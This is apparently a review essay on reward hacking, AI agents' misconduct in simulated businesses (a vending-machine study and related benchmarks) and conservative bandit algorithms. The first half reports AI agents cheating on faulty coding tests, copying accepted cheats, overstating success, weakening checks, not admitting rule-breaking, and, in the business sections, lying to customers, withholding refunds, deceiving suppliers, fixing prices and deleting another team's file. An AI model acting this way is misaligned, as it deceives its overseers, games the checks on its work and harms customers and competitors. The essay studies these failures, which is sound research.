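In an example with one quality of each kind, w and r are 1, λ is 0.5, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The program has 10 units of effort. People would want it to spend 5 on each quality, for a total value of 4.47. Its weights are 1 and 0.5, so it spends 8 on the measured quality and 2 on the other, for a total value of 4.24. Moving from 5 and 5 to 8 and 2 raises the proxy and lowers the true value, which fits the 2022 definition.

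Wang and Huang prove that some loss of this kind always occurs under their assumptions, and conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". The loss in this example is only 5 per cent, but it grows to 29 per cent as λ approaches 1 and the program abandons the unmeasured quality. The theorem confirms that evaluation can't be perfect, but doesn't establish whether the damage is serious.

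Their main addition to the economics is an index meant to predict the damage before anyone deploys the system. It divides the weight the program gives each quality by the weight people give it. An index below 1 does not always mean that the program puts too little effort into a quality, although they state that it does, even for qualities the evaluation measures. If r falls to 0.5 in the example, the measured quality has an index of 0.75, yet the program spends 6.9 units on it, well above the ideal 5. This happens because effort depends on how the two indexes compare, and the unmeasured quality's index is lower still, at 0.5. A company could use the index to see which of several equally important qualities its program will neglect most, but not to tell whether any one of them gets enough effort.

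Their argument about tools is more useful to a business. An agent that can use several tools may go wrong with any single tool or any pair of tools. If every pair matters, 10 tools give 55 things to check and 100 tools give 5,050. A company that pays for five checks per tool covers 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. This may overstate the problem, because one test of the finished work can catch faults from many combinations at once. Still, evaluation is likely to fall behind if it grows only in proportion to the number of tools.

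### People who game the algorithm

Samuele Murtinu's viewpoint *When Does Artificial Intelligence Trigger Employees to “Game the System”?* (2025), published by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research and analytics, reverses the roles in reward hacking, with people gaming the AI system. Uber drivers coordinate when they log in and out so that the company's software detects a shortage and raises the price. Since workers cannot see inside the algorithm, they focus on the data it collects about them.

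Uber wants prices to reflect real scarcity, and it infers scarcity partly from which drivers are logged in. Drivers, rather than the software, exploit this proxy by logging off together, which makes this the only one of the four failures that involves adversaries. Training the algorithm to better meet its own objective wouldn't fix the problem. Uber would need a measure of supply that drivers can't manipulate by logging off together.

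Murtinu's second case is further from reward hacking. A chief executive gives AI to every department without knowing how much it should improve their work. If it could double a team's output, the team might deliver 20 per cent more and use the rest of the gain to work less. The team is hiding what it could do, which is a problem of missing information, rather than raising a score at the expense of the goal. Murtinu proposes paid training time and a bonus for departments that outperform the others. The bonus makes sense if departments agree to hold back together, but it has to rank them by something measurable. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a strong contest on measured output draws effort away from everything else.

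INSEAD's working paper *Programmable Incentives* applies one scheme to employees, suppliers and AI agents. It defines programmable incentives as adaptive software that rewards, penalises or grants access in response to signals about behaviour in real time. The scheme has six layers: contribution, measurement, incentive unit, allocation logic, governance and feedback. The paper argues that older incentive theory dealt with one employer and one employee whose effort was hard to observe, while a company that runs on AI can continuously observe a great deal about many actors.

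The proposal draws on multitask theory, which also gives reason for caution about it. Finer observation helps by measuring some tasks that were previously unmeasured, but the remaining unmeasured tasks then compete with a much denser set of rewards. Using a single scheme for suppliers and programs also hides a difference between them. Lower pay per contribution may make a supplier less inclined to chase the metric, but it does not change the behavior of a program whose whole reward has shrunk in proportion.

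### Reward hacking under its own name

Benjamin Van Roy teaches reward hacking to management science students at Stanford in close to its technical sense. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) starts with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. The king described his preferences inaccurately, and a genie optimised for that description. Van Roy calls the result reward hacking and warns that it can also occur when a program learns rewards from people's choices.

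Van Roy's example comes from an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. People compared pairs of short clips and picked the one they preferred, and a program inferred the reward from their choices. To get a key in the game, a player has to climb a ladder. People preferred clips in which the character was getting closer to the key, but the program assumed they were judging only what happened in each clip, not where it would lead. It concluded that the top of the ladder was good in itself, climbed there and stopped. Van Roy proposes assuming instead that people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the position where it ends. He also suggests that a system should keep asking people what they want while it acts, which could prevent the worst results of a misunderstood request.

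In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School combines the technical concept with an explanation from social psychology. Vaid cites Skalse and colleagues and defines reward hacking as earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. In 17 experiments, 20,111 AI agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. They could submit honest code, report the fault or, against their instructions, cheat by writing code to fit the test.

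Only 7 per cent of agents cheated in the basic version when they worked alone. In another experiment, 30 of 68 solitary agents cheated when the instructions added that the system accepts code which passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, and with no earlier work by teammates to look at, 4 of 68 did. This resembles Kerr's folly, because the rule required honest work but agents were told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

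Teammates' behaviour had an even stronger effect. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. Vaid compares this to people who break a rule more readily after seeing others break it with approval. Some of the results support a simpler explanation, that the cheat showed agents how to pass an otherwise impossible test. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Approval also mattered, since a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

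Management research considers how agents influence one another, which a formula for one agent and one reward leaves out. The remedy can therefore include warnings from honest agents, though a company would still benefit from repairing the test. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, these warnings held cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent when honest agents stayed silent. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the figures are weak evidence of how often such cheating starts in ordinary work.

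It is unclear how common the term "reward hacking" has become in IS and management journals. Van Roy and Vaid use it, but in lecture notes and a preprint rather than journal articles. Murtinu writes of "gaming the system", and INSEAD's abstract uses "behavioral alignment problem". Counting the exact phrase would understate the discipline's interest because it would miss work by Kerr, Holmström and Milgrom.

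### The evidence in late 2026

Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice with some care. That is no longer true of AI agents that write software. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects recent cases. The evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts on tasks in an early version of one programming test. In June the software company Cursor used an AI auditor to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another programming test, and judged that the model had looked up a known solution in 63 per cent of the successful attempts. In July OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to find the answers to a test they were taking.

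Simple instructions have done little to prevent reward hacking. In a 2025 METR experiment, a model cheated in 80 per cent of runs, and just as often when asked not to cheat. When asked to use only methods the task's designer would have intended, it cheated in 95 per cent.

AI models also cheat outside tests. The research group Transluce examined real sessions between programmers and their AI assistants and found high rates of assistants overstating their success or weakening checks on their work. Nearly 2 per cent of the sessions in one collection contained a severe case. Proxy rewards can also produce odd habits. When OpenAI trained a model to have a "nerdy" personality, the reward happened to favour mentions of mischievous creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT began to bring up goblins.

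Rogero reports mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's models. The ImpossibleBench benchmark showed the same pattern, but with Claude as the exception. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. There is stronger evidence that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. When developers block one way to cheat, agents often look for another.

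Making tests harder to exploit reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. Developers can also monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, but training against those signs carries the risk of concealment that Jha and colleagues describe. A more counterintuitive method is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is allowed. The model then learns to exploit loopholes as a way of following instructions, and is less likely to learn deception and sabotage as well. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and have found gaps in it.

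Test results vary widely between models. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds rates of 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, with a range from 1.2 to 7.8, so small differences among the best performers are a weak basis for a buyer's choice. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

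These tests cover more kinds of behavior than the 2022 definition does. According to Faisal, Gray Swan includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would class this as a negative side effect, like the broken vase. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts as cheating any action that the rules prohibit or that falls outside the permitted scope. By that standard, all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most did not admit it when asked. An agent can break a rule without exploiting any gap between a proxy and an objective. A profit-seeking agent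 does this if it lies to a customer to make more money.

The distinction matters when someone has to fix the system. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flaws in the reward, which call for a different reward, from gaps in the environment, which call for repairs or stricter limits, though it acknowledges that the two overlap. The agent in the shared file store might have needed only a lock on other teams' files. The public uses the term even more loosely. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 user complaints about AI agents. The site's automatic classifier labelled 217 of them, or 6 per cent, as reward hacking. The largest category was overeagerness, with 1,566.

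## The Harvard vending machine study and misalignment as business misconduct

Eugene Soltes, a professor of business administration at Harvard Business School, and Harper Jung, a doctoral student there in accounting and management, gave AI agents a simulated vending machine business and told them to make as much money as possible. Some of the agents lied to customers, withheld refunds and fixed prices with competitors. Soltes and Jung called this misconduct, where an AI researcher would call it misalignment. Their term raises questions of law and liability that the technical terms leave out. It is doubtful that the agents were reward hacking, though, because their instructions were to maximise money.

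### The simulated business

The vending machine business comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation by Andon Labs, which tests AI models in realistic business operations. According to Anthropic, Andon Labs built it because a model is economically useful only if it can work for days or weeks without human help. Early models did this poorly. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine and announced that the business was closing. When the daily charges continued, it sent an emergency complaint about unauthorised fees.

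Soltes and Jung worked with Andon Labs to study newer models. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* outlines their 2026 working paper. Yamashita (2026) gives the paper's title as "Robber Bots" and adds details in *AIに自販機経営を1年任せてみた*, an article for the Japanese news site ITmedia. The study covered 20 models from eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Over 137 runs, agents managed a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. An agent worked alone in some runs, while in others four agents competed for the same customers and could email one another.

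Each agent started with $500, 20 cans of Coca-Cola and 20 bags of crisps. It had to find suppliers, negotiate with them, set prices and answer complaints. It paid $2 a day to operate, plus $100 for every million tokens, the word fragments a language model writes in, so an agent that wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning about a $2.50 refund would spend 50 cents on the decision.

The Gazette reports that nobody told the agents to cut legal or ethical corners, or not to. The instruction sounds less neutral in Yamashita's account, which says the agent was told to do anything to maximise its bank balance after a year, and that only this balance would count. A new employee would probably assume that the law still applied, but "do anything" is closer to permission than saying nothing about limits would have been.

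### What the agents did

Yamashita describes several kinds of misconduct:

| Conduct | Example |
|---|---|
| **Refusing refunds on false grounds** | Agents cited a non-existent food safety policy against refunds for opened products. Qwen3 235B refused a refund for lack of a photograph, although the email system could not carry pictures. |
| **Lying about refunds** | Claude Opus 4.6 told a customer that it had processed a refund, but never paid, even after a reminder. |
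| **Deceiving suppliers** | Claude Opus 4.6 invented a much lower quote from another supplier and got 24 per cent off. |
| **Fixing prices** | GLM-5 proposed to its competitors a minimum price of $2 for most products. |
| **Punishing a competitor** | Gemini 2.5 Pro told GPT-5.1, which was selling cola more cheaply than the other members of their purchasing group, to raise its price or leave for good. It then shut GPT-5.1 out of all later joint orders. |

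Three agents formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member found another undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war". An agent's conduct could also get worse during a run. Claude Opus 4.5 paid every refund at first, then paid them less readily, and in the competitive version paid none after day 200.

Soltes told the Gazette that the misconduct was "deliberately done by agents to maximize profitability". He and Jung had read the agents' emails and the reasoning they wrote before acting. These records are good evidence that an agent chose a lie for its effect on profit, as with the invented quote, but weaker evidence that agents meant to cheat individual customers out of refunds. The agents at first weighed each refund request but later dismissed most of them, often without review, to save the cost of thinking. Ignoring complaints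 may have been a deliberate policy, but an agent that never reviewed a claim did not decide to cheat that particular customer.

Soltes compares this neglect to human short-sightedness and bias. It may also have been a sensible response to the fee, depending on how much business the unhappy customers would later have taken elsewhere.

### How common the misconduct was

Soltes and Jung give examples rather than rates. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), from MIT and Andon Labs, point out this gap and partly fill it in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. They analysed 2,583 emails between agents in 20 runs of the competitive version, with 13 models. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or an attempt to collude on prices. A language model classified the emails, and a program checked factual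 claims against the simulation's records.

By this measure, about 325 of the emails (12.6 per cent) were misaligned. Every run contained some, and about three quarters of the agents sent at least one. False claims were much more common than collusion, so the cartels are not typical of the misconduct. The sample left out emails to customers, so the figures don't measure how often agents withheld refunds.

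The odds of an agent sending a misaligned reply were also 1.65 times as high when the email it received was misaligned, which would turn a 10 per cent chance into about 15 per cent. The increase was similar when stock ran low. Li and colleagues present these as associations and do not claim causation.

### Is this reward hacking?

*CoffeeBench* (2026), another business simulation, contains a clear case of reward hacking for comparison. Two coffee roasters with a revenue target, both run by GPT-6 Astra, sold each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each booked $30,000 in revenue, but neither was any better off.

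The vending agents' gains were real within the simulation. Keeping a refund or getting a discount left an agent with more money. If the owner wanted only a high balance, the proxy and the objective were identical, and nothing could raise one while lowering the other. Skalse and colleagues' formal definition of a hackable proxy applies only if the owner wanted something more, such as profit without legal trouble. Suppose an agent can earn $1,000 honestly, or $1,200 through a cartel that exposes its owner to $500 in expected legal costs. The cartel raises the balance by $200 but leaves the owner $300 worse off, so on this reading the balance is a hackable proxy. The definition doesn't determine which reading is right because it takes the true objective as given.

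The vending machine study is a closer match to what Amodei and colleagues call negative side effects, meaning harm to things the objective does not mention. The instruction left out customers, competitors and the law, much as the cleaning robot's reward left out the vase. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes alignment in these terms, as getting software to respect boundaries that people take for granted.

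Even so, the vase is an imperfect comparison. The robot saves time by knocking the vase over but gains nothing from the damage itself, whereas the money a customer loses is the agent's profit. A cleaning robot can also try to leave everything except the dirt as it was, but a business can't limit its effects this way, because even an honest price cut takes customers from its competitors.

### Would stating the rules have helped?

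If missing constraints caused the misconduct, adding them should reduce it. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a test with price-setting AI agents. When the prompt asked only for maximum profit, the average profit gain was 0.202, on a scale that usually runs from 0 (competition) to 1 (monopoly) in such research. When the prompt also said to avoid collusion, the gain fell to 0.000 and the average price fell from $1.554 to $1.474. The first result varied widely (±0.160), but the change is consistent with the agents having lacked only the instruction.

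Other experiments are less encouraging. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that specific prohibitions made language models less likely to carry out unethical instructions, but usually did not stop them altogether. In Vaid's experiments, most agents broke an explicit rule after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

Models also behave differently under the same goal. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but it did so less often than earlier models, and the company found none of the deception it had seen in them. Opus 4.8 also performed worse. Deception returned with Claude Fable 5, which, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, lied to a supplier about a competing quote, planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock, and formed cartels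 in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record on the test while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

Li and colleagues compared 13 models and found that a model's performance ranking did not predict how often it sent misaligned emails, so misconduct may not be as profitable as these cases suggest. A profit goal does not make misconduct inevitable. In CoffeeBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had a revenue target, but it turned down the sham coffee sale because the revenue would have "no real economic substance". Developers can evidently influence how a model fills the gaps in its instructions.

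### What the language of misconduct adds

Li and colleagues base their categories on competition law and rules against deceptive trade, which already distinguish the harm a business may do to its competitors from the harm it may not. Under these categories, an agent may cut its own prices, and agents may pool orders to meet a supplier's minimum. A proposal to fix retail prices counts as misaligned even if nobody acts on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's purchasing group was therefore acceptable until it pressured GPT-5.1 over the price of cola. A general penalty for side effects could not make this distinction, so the business vocabulary is more precise here than the technical one.

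Treating misalignment as business misconduct also supplies a standard from outside the company. Rivasseau (2026) observes that research on scheming and misalignment has concentrated on risks to the companies that deploy AI agents, and studies the opposite danger, agents that protect a company's interests against the law or human well-being. Most of the vending agents' misconduct is of this second kind. In Jha and colleagues' terms, an agent that makes money as instructed by cheating customers can succeed at task reliability but fail at social judiciousness. In legal scholarship, *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.6's price coordination as an example of "AI collusion", in which agents cooperate against the aims of society or the law.

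Soltes also asks whether liability for an agent's misconduct lies with the company that deployed it, the developer of the model or the manager who chose to use it. He thinks the manager may be the most straightforward answer, but a manager who has to check every decision loses much of the efficiency expected from the agent. American prosecutors already ask companies related questions. The law firm Haynes Boone's guide, *Best Practices for Addressing the DOJ's Expectations for AI Risk Management*, lists two from guidance that the Justice Department revised in September 2024: whether a company tests its AI against its code of conduct, and how quickly it can correct decisions that conflict with its values.

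Experimental evidence supports looking at the manager. Köbis and colleagues ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports that people cheated more when they could leave the act to an AI system, especially when they only had to set a high-level goal. "Maximise the bank balance" is such a goal. It lets managers profit from methods they never had to request, which recalls Kerr's point that some organisations privately want the behaviour they reward.

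### Motive and deterrence

Soltes says the agents' reasoning logs can sometimes resemble *mens rea*, the "guilty mind" that criminal law uses to establish intent. The logs show agents choosing means to an end. But the vending agents had nothing to gain, so an investigator who treats the case as ordinary fraud may look for greed in the agent and overlook the goal its owner set.

The comparison with companies works better for circumstances than for motives. Businesses in trouble are under pressure to break rules, and agents seem to respond to similar conditions. Besides the effect of low stock that Li and colleagues found, *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) reports that many agent-run businesses in its simulation went bankrupt, and that pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose. Those tools were often harmful and included dark web activities. A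 company can therefore watch its agents more closely when sales fall, without deciding whether an agent can have a motive.

Deterrence carries over less well. Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. An agent that maximises a bank balance might respond to fines, but only as a cost. Suppose a cartel earns $200, the authorities catch one cartel in ten, and the fine is $1,000. The expected gain is

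200 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 100

A fine of $3,000 turns this into an expected loss of $100, so the agent should stop. But if it can hide its emails well enough to halve the risk of detection, the cartel pays again:

200 − 0.05 × 3,000 = 50

Human offenders can make the same calculation, but shame or fear of prison also restrains many of them. This is another reason to penalize the firm or developer, as Emory University proposes.

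## Safe exploration as a limit on lost revenue in online commerce

Unlike the agents in the vending machine study, which had finished training before they dealt with customers, many systems in online commerce learn from live customers by trying out web pages, advertisements or prices and keeping what sells. Safe exploration, or keeping harm within a limit while a system learns, is therefore a practical problem for the companies that run these systems. Researchers have worked out such limits in detail, but the harm they limit is usually the company's own lost revenue.

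### Exploration in management research

Management scholars already had their own meaning for "exploration". March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, contrasted exploring new possibilities with exploiting old certainties. Exploration includes search, experiment and risk-taking, while exploitation includes refinement, production and efficiency. An organisation needs both, but they compete for the same resources.

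March worried that organisations explore too little. Exploitation brings returns soon and fairly reliably, whereas the returns from exploration are uncertain, come later and often appear in another part of the organisation. An organisation that learns from its results therefore keeps getting better at what it already does, which makes trying anything else less attractive. March thought this could work in the short run but be "self-destructive in the long run".

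He illustrated the point with a simulation in which 50 people hold beliefs about 30 facts, and an official code records the organisation's beliefs about the same facts. People gradually adopt the code's beliefs, and the code is updated to reflect the beliefs of people who are right about more of the facts than it is. The organisation's beliefs ended up most accurate when its members adopted the code slowly, because the code could be improved only by people who still disagreed with it.

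The idea came partly from AI. *Organizations as Artificial Intelligences* (Csaszar and Steinberger, 2022) reviews more than 100 works of organisation theory that draw on AI research. It traces March's terms, exploration and exploitation, to the computer scientist John Holland, whom March cites in his first sentence. Holland studied genetic algorithms, programs that improve solutions by mutating and recombining them, and used the mathematics of slot machines to analyse how much such a program should explore. March's simulation is a kind of genetic algorithm.

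Ideas have also moved from management research to AI. Herbert Simon, for example, attributed his AI work on problem-solving to his earlier research on organisations. But Csaszar and Steinberger give no example of AI researchers taking the concept of exploration from management.

March and the researchers who study safe exploration describe the same trade-off between trying new options and using known ones, but March wanted organisations to experiment more, while the researchers want to stop learning systems from experimenting dangerously. These aims can be compatible, because a manager who knows the most an experiment can cost may be more willing to allow one.

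### A floor under revenue

Holland's slot machines are the basis of the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines, called arms, whose average payouts differ and are unknown. In each round the gambler picks one arm and sees only what that arm pays. Regret is the gap between the gambler's winnings and what the best arm would have paid. An online shop with several designs for its home page has the same problem, with designs as arms and clicks or sales as winnings.

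Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) added a safety limit to this problem in *Conservative Bandits*. They were computing scientists at the University of Alberta, not business researchers, but they opened with a business example. The manager of a fictional company, Zonlex, wants a bandit algorithm to choose the content of its landing page. Such algorithms experiment wildly at first, and Zonlex needs its cash, so its revenue must never fall more than 10 per cent below the current level.

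Let r₀ be the expected reward of the default, here the current page, and let r₁, r₂ and so on be the expected rewards of the pages chosen in rounds 1, 2 and so on. The limit is

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ ≥ (1 − α) × t × r₀ for every round t

The company sets α, the share of revenue that it is willing to risk. For Zonlex α is 0.1. The algorithm, Conservative UCB, then works as follows in each round:

1. From the results so far, it calculates for each new page a range that very probably contains the page's true average.
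2. It takes the page with the highest upper end as its candidate. The standard method, UCB (upper confidence bound), would show this page at once, which gives little-tested pages the benefit of the doubt.
3. It adds up a cautious total, in which the candidate and all earlier trials count only at the lower end of their ranges.
4. If the cautious total still meets the limit, it shows the candidate. Otherwise it shows the default.

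As an invented example, suppose the current page earns 100 a day and Zonlex must have averaged at least 90 a day so far. The budget is the amount by which the cautious total exceeds this requirement, so each day on the current page adds 10. An untested page might earn nothing, so trying it for a day could use up 90 of the budget. Zonlex therefore needs nine days on the current page for each such trial.

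| End of day | What Zonlex has done | Cautious total | Required total | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Shown the current page every day | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| 10 | Tried the new page for a day | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 19 | Gone back to the current page for nine days | 1,800 | 1,710 | 90 |
| 20 | Tried the new page again | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0 |

Trials become cheaper as evidence accumulates. If the results now show that the new page earns at least 60 a day, the algorithm counts the two past trial days as 60 each instead of 0, which raises the budget to 120. Each further trial costs 90 − 60 = 30, so Zonlex can run four in a row. Once the lower estimate reaches 90, trials cost nothing.

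Zonlex has simpler options, but they waste time or money. It could run an A/B test, showing new pages to 10 per cent of visitors, but finding out which of two similar pages is better may take too long. It could also build up its whole budget before experimenting. To guarantee that it stayed within a 10 per cent limit, a company with a five-year plan would have to use its current page for four and a half years and experiment only in the last six months.

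Wu and colleagues analysed a less extreme version of building the budget first and found that it multiplies the worst-case regret by roughly ten or more when α is 0.1, whereas Conservative UCB only adds an amount to it. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid such an addition, even if the company checks the limit only at the end. Zonlex therefore gives up little in the worst case by insisting on the limit throughout.

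The guarantee covers only expected revenue, and it holds with a high probability that the company chooses, not with certainty. Zonlex could meet the limit and still have an unlucky month in which actual revenue falls by more than 10 per cent, which matters to a company that is short of cash.

### Different visitors, and a limit on every round

A shop can usually earn more by showing different things to different people. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extended the limit on lost revenue to this case, with personalised advertising as the main application. Van Roy, the Stanford lecturer on reward hacking, was a co-author, and two of the paper's authors worked at the software company Adobe.

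In the model, the expected reward is a weighted sum of features describing the visitor and the advertisement, with unknown weights. The algorithm keeps a set of plausible weights and picks the advertisement that has the highest expected reward under the most favourable of them. It shows that advertisement only if total revenue would meet the limit even under the least favourable weights, and otherwise follows the company's existing strategy.

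As with Zonlex, the guarantee is that, with high probability, total expected revenue stays above the chosen fraction of the existing strategy's at every round. The extra regret from caution eventually stops growing, provided that the existing strategy always earns some minimum. This is an improvement on the 2016 model of Zonlex, where this regret grew with time.

Kazerouni and colleagues imagine a manager who lets the algorithm run only while its losses stay below a threshold, and they want it to "remain alive" long enough for its benefits to show. The limit therefore protects the company from excessive losses and also keeps the manager from ending the experiment too early.

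These algorithms can be too cautious. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a version given exact information about whether it was meeting the limit. Its regret was almost as low as that of an unrestricted algorithm, so most of the added regret came from loose estimates of past performance, not from the limit itself. Their algorithm uses tighter estimates and checks for other safe options before using the default.

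They also considered a manager who checks performance only every few days. If Zonlex's manager checked every tenth day, the company could try the untested page on day 1 and make up the loss over the next nine days. Its total on day 10 would be 900, as before, but the total would be below the original limit for most of the ten days.

In *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020) instead applied the limit to each round separately, a setting they credit to Khezeli and Bitar (2019). Each choice must have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times the default's for that round. Surplus reward from earlier rounds can't offset a later shortfall, so Zonlex could never devote a whole day to a page that might earn nothing.

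The algorithm can still learn because it mixes a little exploration into the default. Suppose a company divides its advertising budget between channels, and its usual division earns 100 a day. If it moves a tenth of the budget to an untested channel, it still earns at least 90 a day, even if that channel earns nothing. This works only for choices that can be blended, such as shares of a budget.

Researchers are still developing both forms of the limit. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the limit in every round. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) has an algorithm learn from people's preferences between options. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, its cautious algorithm never broke the limit and had 1.39 times the regret of an unrestricted algorithm. Always choosing the default did worst, as March would have expected, with 3.5 times the regret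 of the cautious algorithm.

A percentage limit also lets losses add up. Zonlex could lose 10 a day indefinitely, for a total of 10,000 over 1,000 days, without breaking its rule. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) is stricter in this respect, because it lets total expected loss relative to the default grow only logarithmically over time.

### The phrase in information systems journals

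The researchers who set these limits mostly worked in computing and engineering. The term "safe exploration" seems to be rare in IS and e-business journals. In a web search for the phrase that named two leading journals, *MIS Quarterly* and *Information Systems Research*, only one of 20 results used it. However, a single search can't establish how often the term appears across all the journals.

The only result was *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020), published in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems*, which is a computer science journal despite its name. The paper concerns search engines, and the harm is a worse experience for users who see badly ranked results. The algorithm learns a new ranking method from records of the old one and switches only when a cautious estimate of the new method's performance is at least as good as an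 optimistic estimate of the old one's. This rule is stricter than Zonlex's because it allows no planned loss.

Jagerman and colleagues measure the user's experience by clicks, which the algorithm also maximises. A ranking full of misleading headlines could attract more clicks and so count as safe. If the reward is a bad proxy for the user's experience, a limit on lost reward does not reliably protect the user. Conservative bandits therefore offer no protection against reward hacking, which would raise the measured reward.

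IS researchers have also discussed dangers of exploration other than lost revenue. In *Taking the Person Seriously* (*Journal of the Association for Information Systems*), Greene, Shmueli and Ray (2023) warn that random trials may have unforeseen consequences for "unlucky" groups and individuals. One of their examples is Facebook's News Feed, which can show a small set of users items predicted to do less well, to learn more about their preferences.

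Greene and colleagues propose that IS researchers build simulators so that algorithms need fewer live trials on people, a remedy that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also lists. They also doubt that a person can review decisions when an algorithm adapts continuously. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" raises similar doubts about human approval of risky steps. The harms Greene and colleagues discuss include addiction, manipulation and discrimination, which are much closer to the original concern than lost revenue is.

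### What counts as harm

The conservative bandit retains the mathematics of safe exploration. Its limit applies while the system is learning, unlike many of the limits that organisations place around finished systems. It also keeps a remedy from the original research, a trusted back-up that takes over when a trial would be too risky. Wu and colleagues present their work as a new approach to safe exploration. As far as they knew, nobody in that field had studied how to maintain a limit on returns during learning, rather than use one to rule out unsafe final policies.

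The meaning of harm has changed much more. In "Concrete Problems", the robot must never put a wet mop in a socket, even after nine days of careful mopping. Zonlex, however, can risk a day with no revenue after nine ordinary days. Building up an allowance for losses makes sense for money, because later income can replace what is lost, but not for helicopter crashes or injuries to customers.

The basic model cannot represent irreversible harm, because it assumes that each page has a fixed average reward, regardless of what the company showed before, and that the company can always return to the default. Suppose a bad trial permanently drives away a fifth of Zonlex's customers. The default page now earns 80 a day, but the algorithm still assumes 100 and credits each default day with 10 that the company does not have. Garcelon and colleagues give the fear of losing customers as a reason for caution,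 but losing them would undermine the benchmark that their limit relies on.

Lost revenue is not always recoverable either. If Zonlex runs out of cash, no later income can rescue it, and its 10 per cent rule is meant to prevent this. Insolvency is the closest a company comes to the helicopter crash, so the limit does guard against an irreversible disaster, but only one that happens to the company.

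Moradipari and colleagues suggest using the version of the limit that applies to every round in clinical trials, so that experiments do "not cause harm to any single patient's health". The limit does not guarantee this. If the usual treatment helps 80 patients in 100 and α is 0.1, a new one that helps 72 is acceptable, although it helps eight fewer patients in every hundred. Because the limit applies to the average, it also cannot rule out a treatment that works well for most people and badly injures a few.

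### Guarantees in price experiments

Economists have designed experiments with an even stronger guarantee for the firm. Malladi (2025), in *Guarantees in Price Experimentation*, considers a firm that knows only two things about demand, a minimum number of sales at one price and the least and most that sales could fall as the price rises. The firm wants the highest profit it can guarantee.

The firm's best strategy after each period is to assume that buyers are as sensitive to price as possible, draw a straight line through its latest price and sales, and charge the price that would maximise profit on that line.

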